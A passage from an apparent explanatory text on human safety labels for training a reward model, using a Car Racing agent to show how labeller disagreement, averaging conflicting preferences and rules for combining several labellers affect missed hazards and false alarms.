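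A designer could attach other evidence, such as wheel slip or collision data, to clips recorded from a physical car, so that the person knows about ice that the camera did not capture. This would be harder for simulated clips, because the simulator would have to predict wheel slip as well as images.

### People who disagree about what is unsafe

Some disagreements would remain even if labellers saw everything. In Car Racing, they had only one hazard to judge and its edge was visible, yet some clips were still debatable, such as one where the car veered slightly towards the grass but quickly corrected, and another where it took a bend close to the kerb. Dai and colleagues' annotators, who judged the safety of written answers, agreed only 66.5 per cent of the time. Wu also cites a study in which people's preferences diverged for systematic reasons on more than 30 per cent of examples, so collecting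 more preferences would not cancel out the differences.

Training on conflicting labels produces a compromise. Suppose one person calls the first clip unsafe because the car brushes the kerb, which gives μ = 0, and another calls both clips safe and prefers the first for its speed, which gives μ = 0.75. The average is 0.375, so the reward model learns to score the second clip 0.51 higher. The model gives brushing the kerb a small penalty that enough extra speed can outweigh, although the first person would rule it out and the second thinks it is fine.

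A designer can choose a rule for combining the safety answers instead. Suppose five people independently judge each clip, and each misses a visible hazard 10 per cent of the time and raises a false alarm on 2 per cent of safe clips:

| Rule | Hazards missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One labeller | 10% | 2% |
| Majority of five | 0.9% | under 0.01% |
| Any one of five | 0.001% | 9.6% |

Acting on any single warning suits hazards that could kill someone, but the agent will then avoid some safe places, and the most cautious labeller will decide every borderline clip. A majority vote is better for minor hazards. Both rules need five people to label every pair, which takes about five and a half hours in total for the 500 Car Racing pairs, instead of 66 minutes for one person. To save time, a designer could have one person label everything and send the other four only the clips that person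 called unsafe or skipped, but any hazard the first person missed would stay missed.

A written definition can settle some cases before labelling starts. Two people can apply "any wheel over the kerb" to the same clip and get the same answer, but with "driving too close to the edge" each must decide how close is too close.
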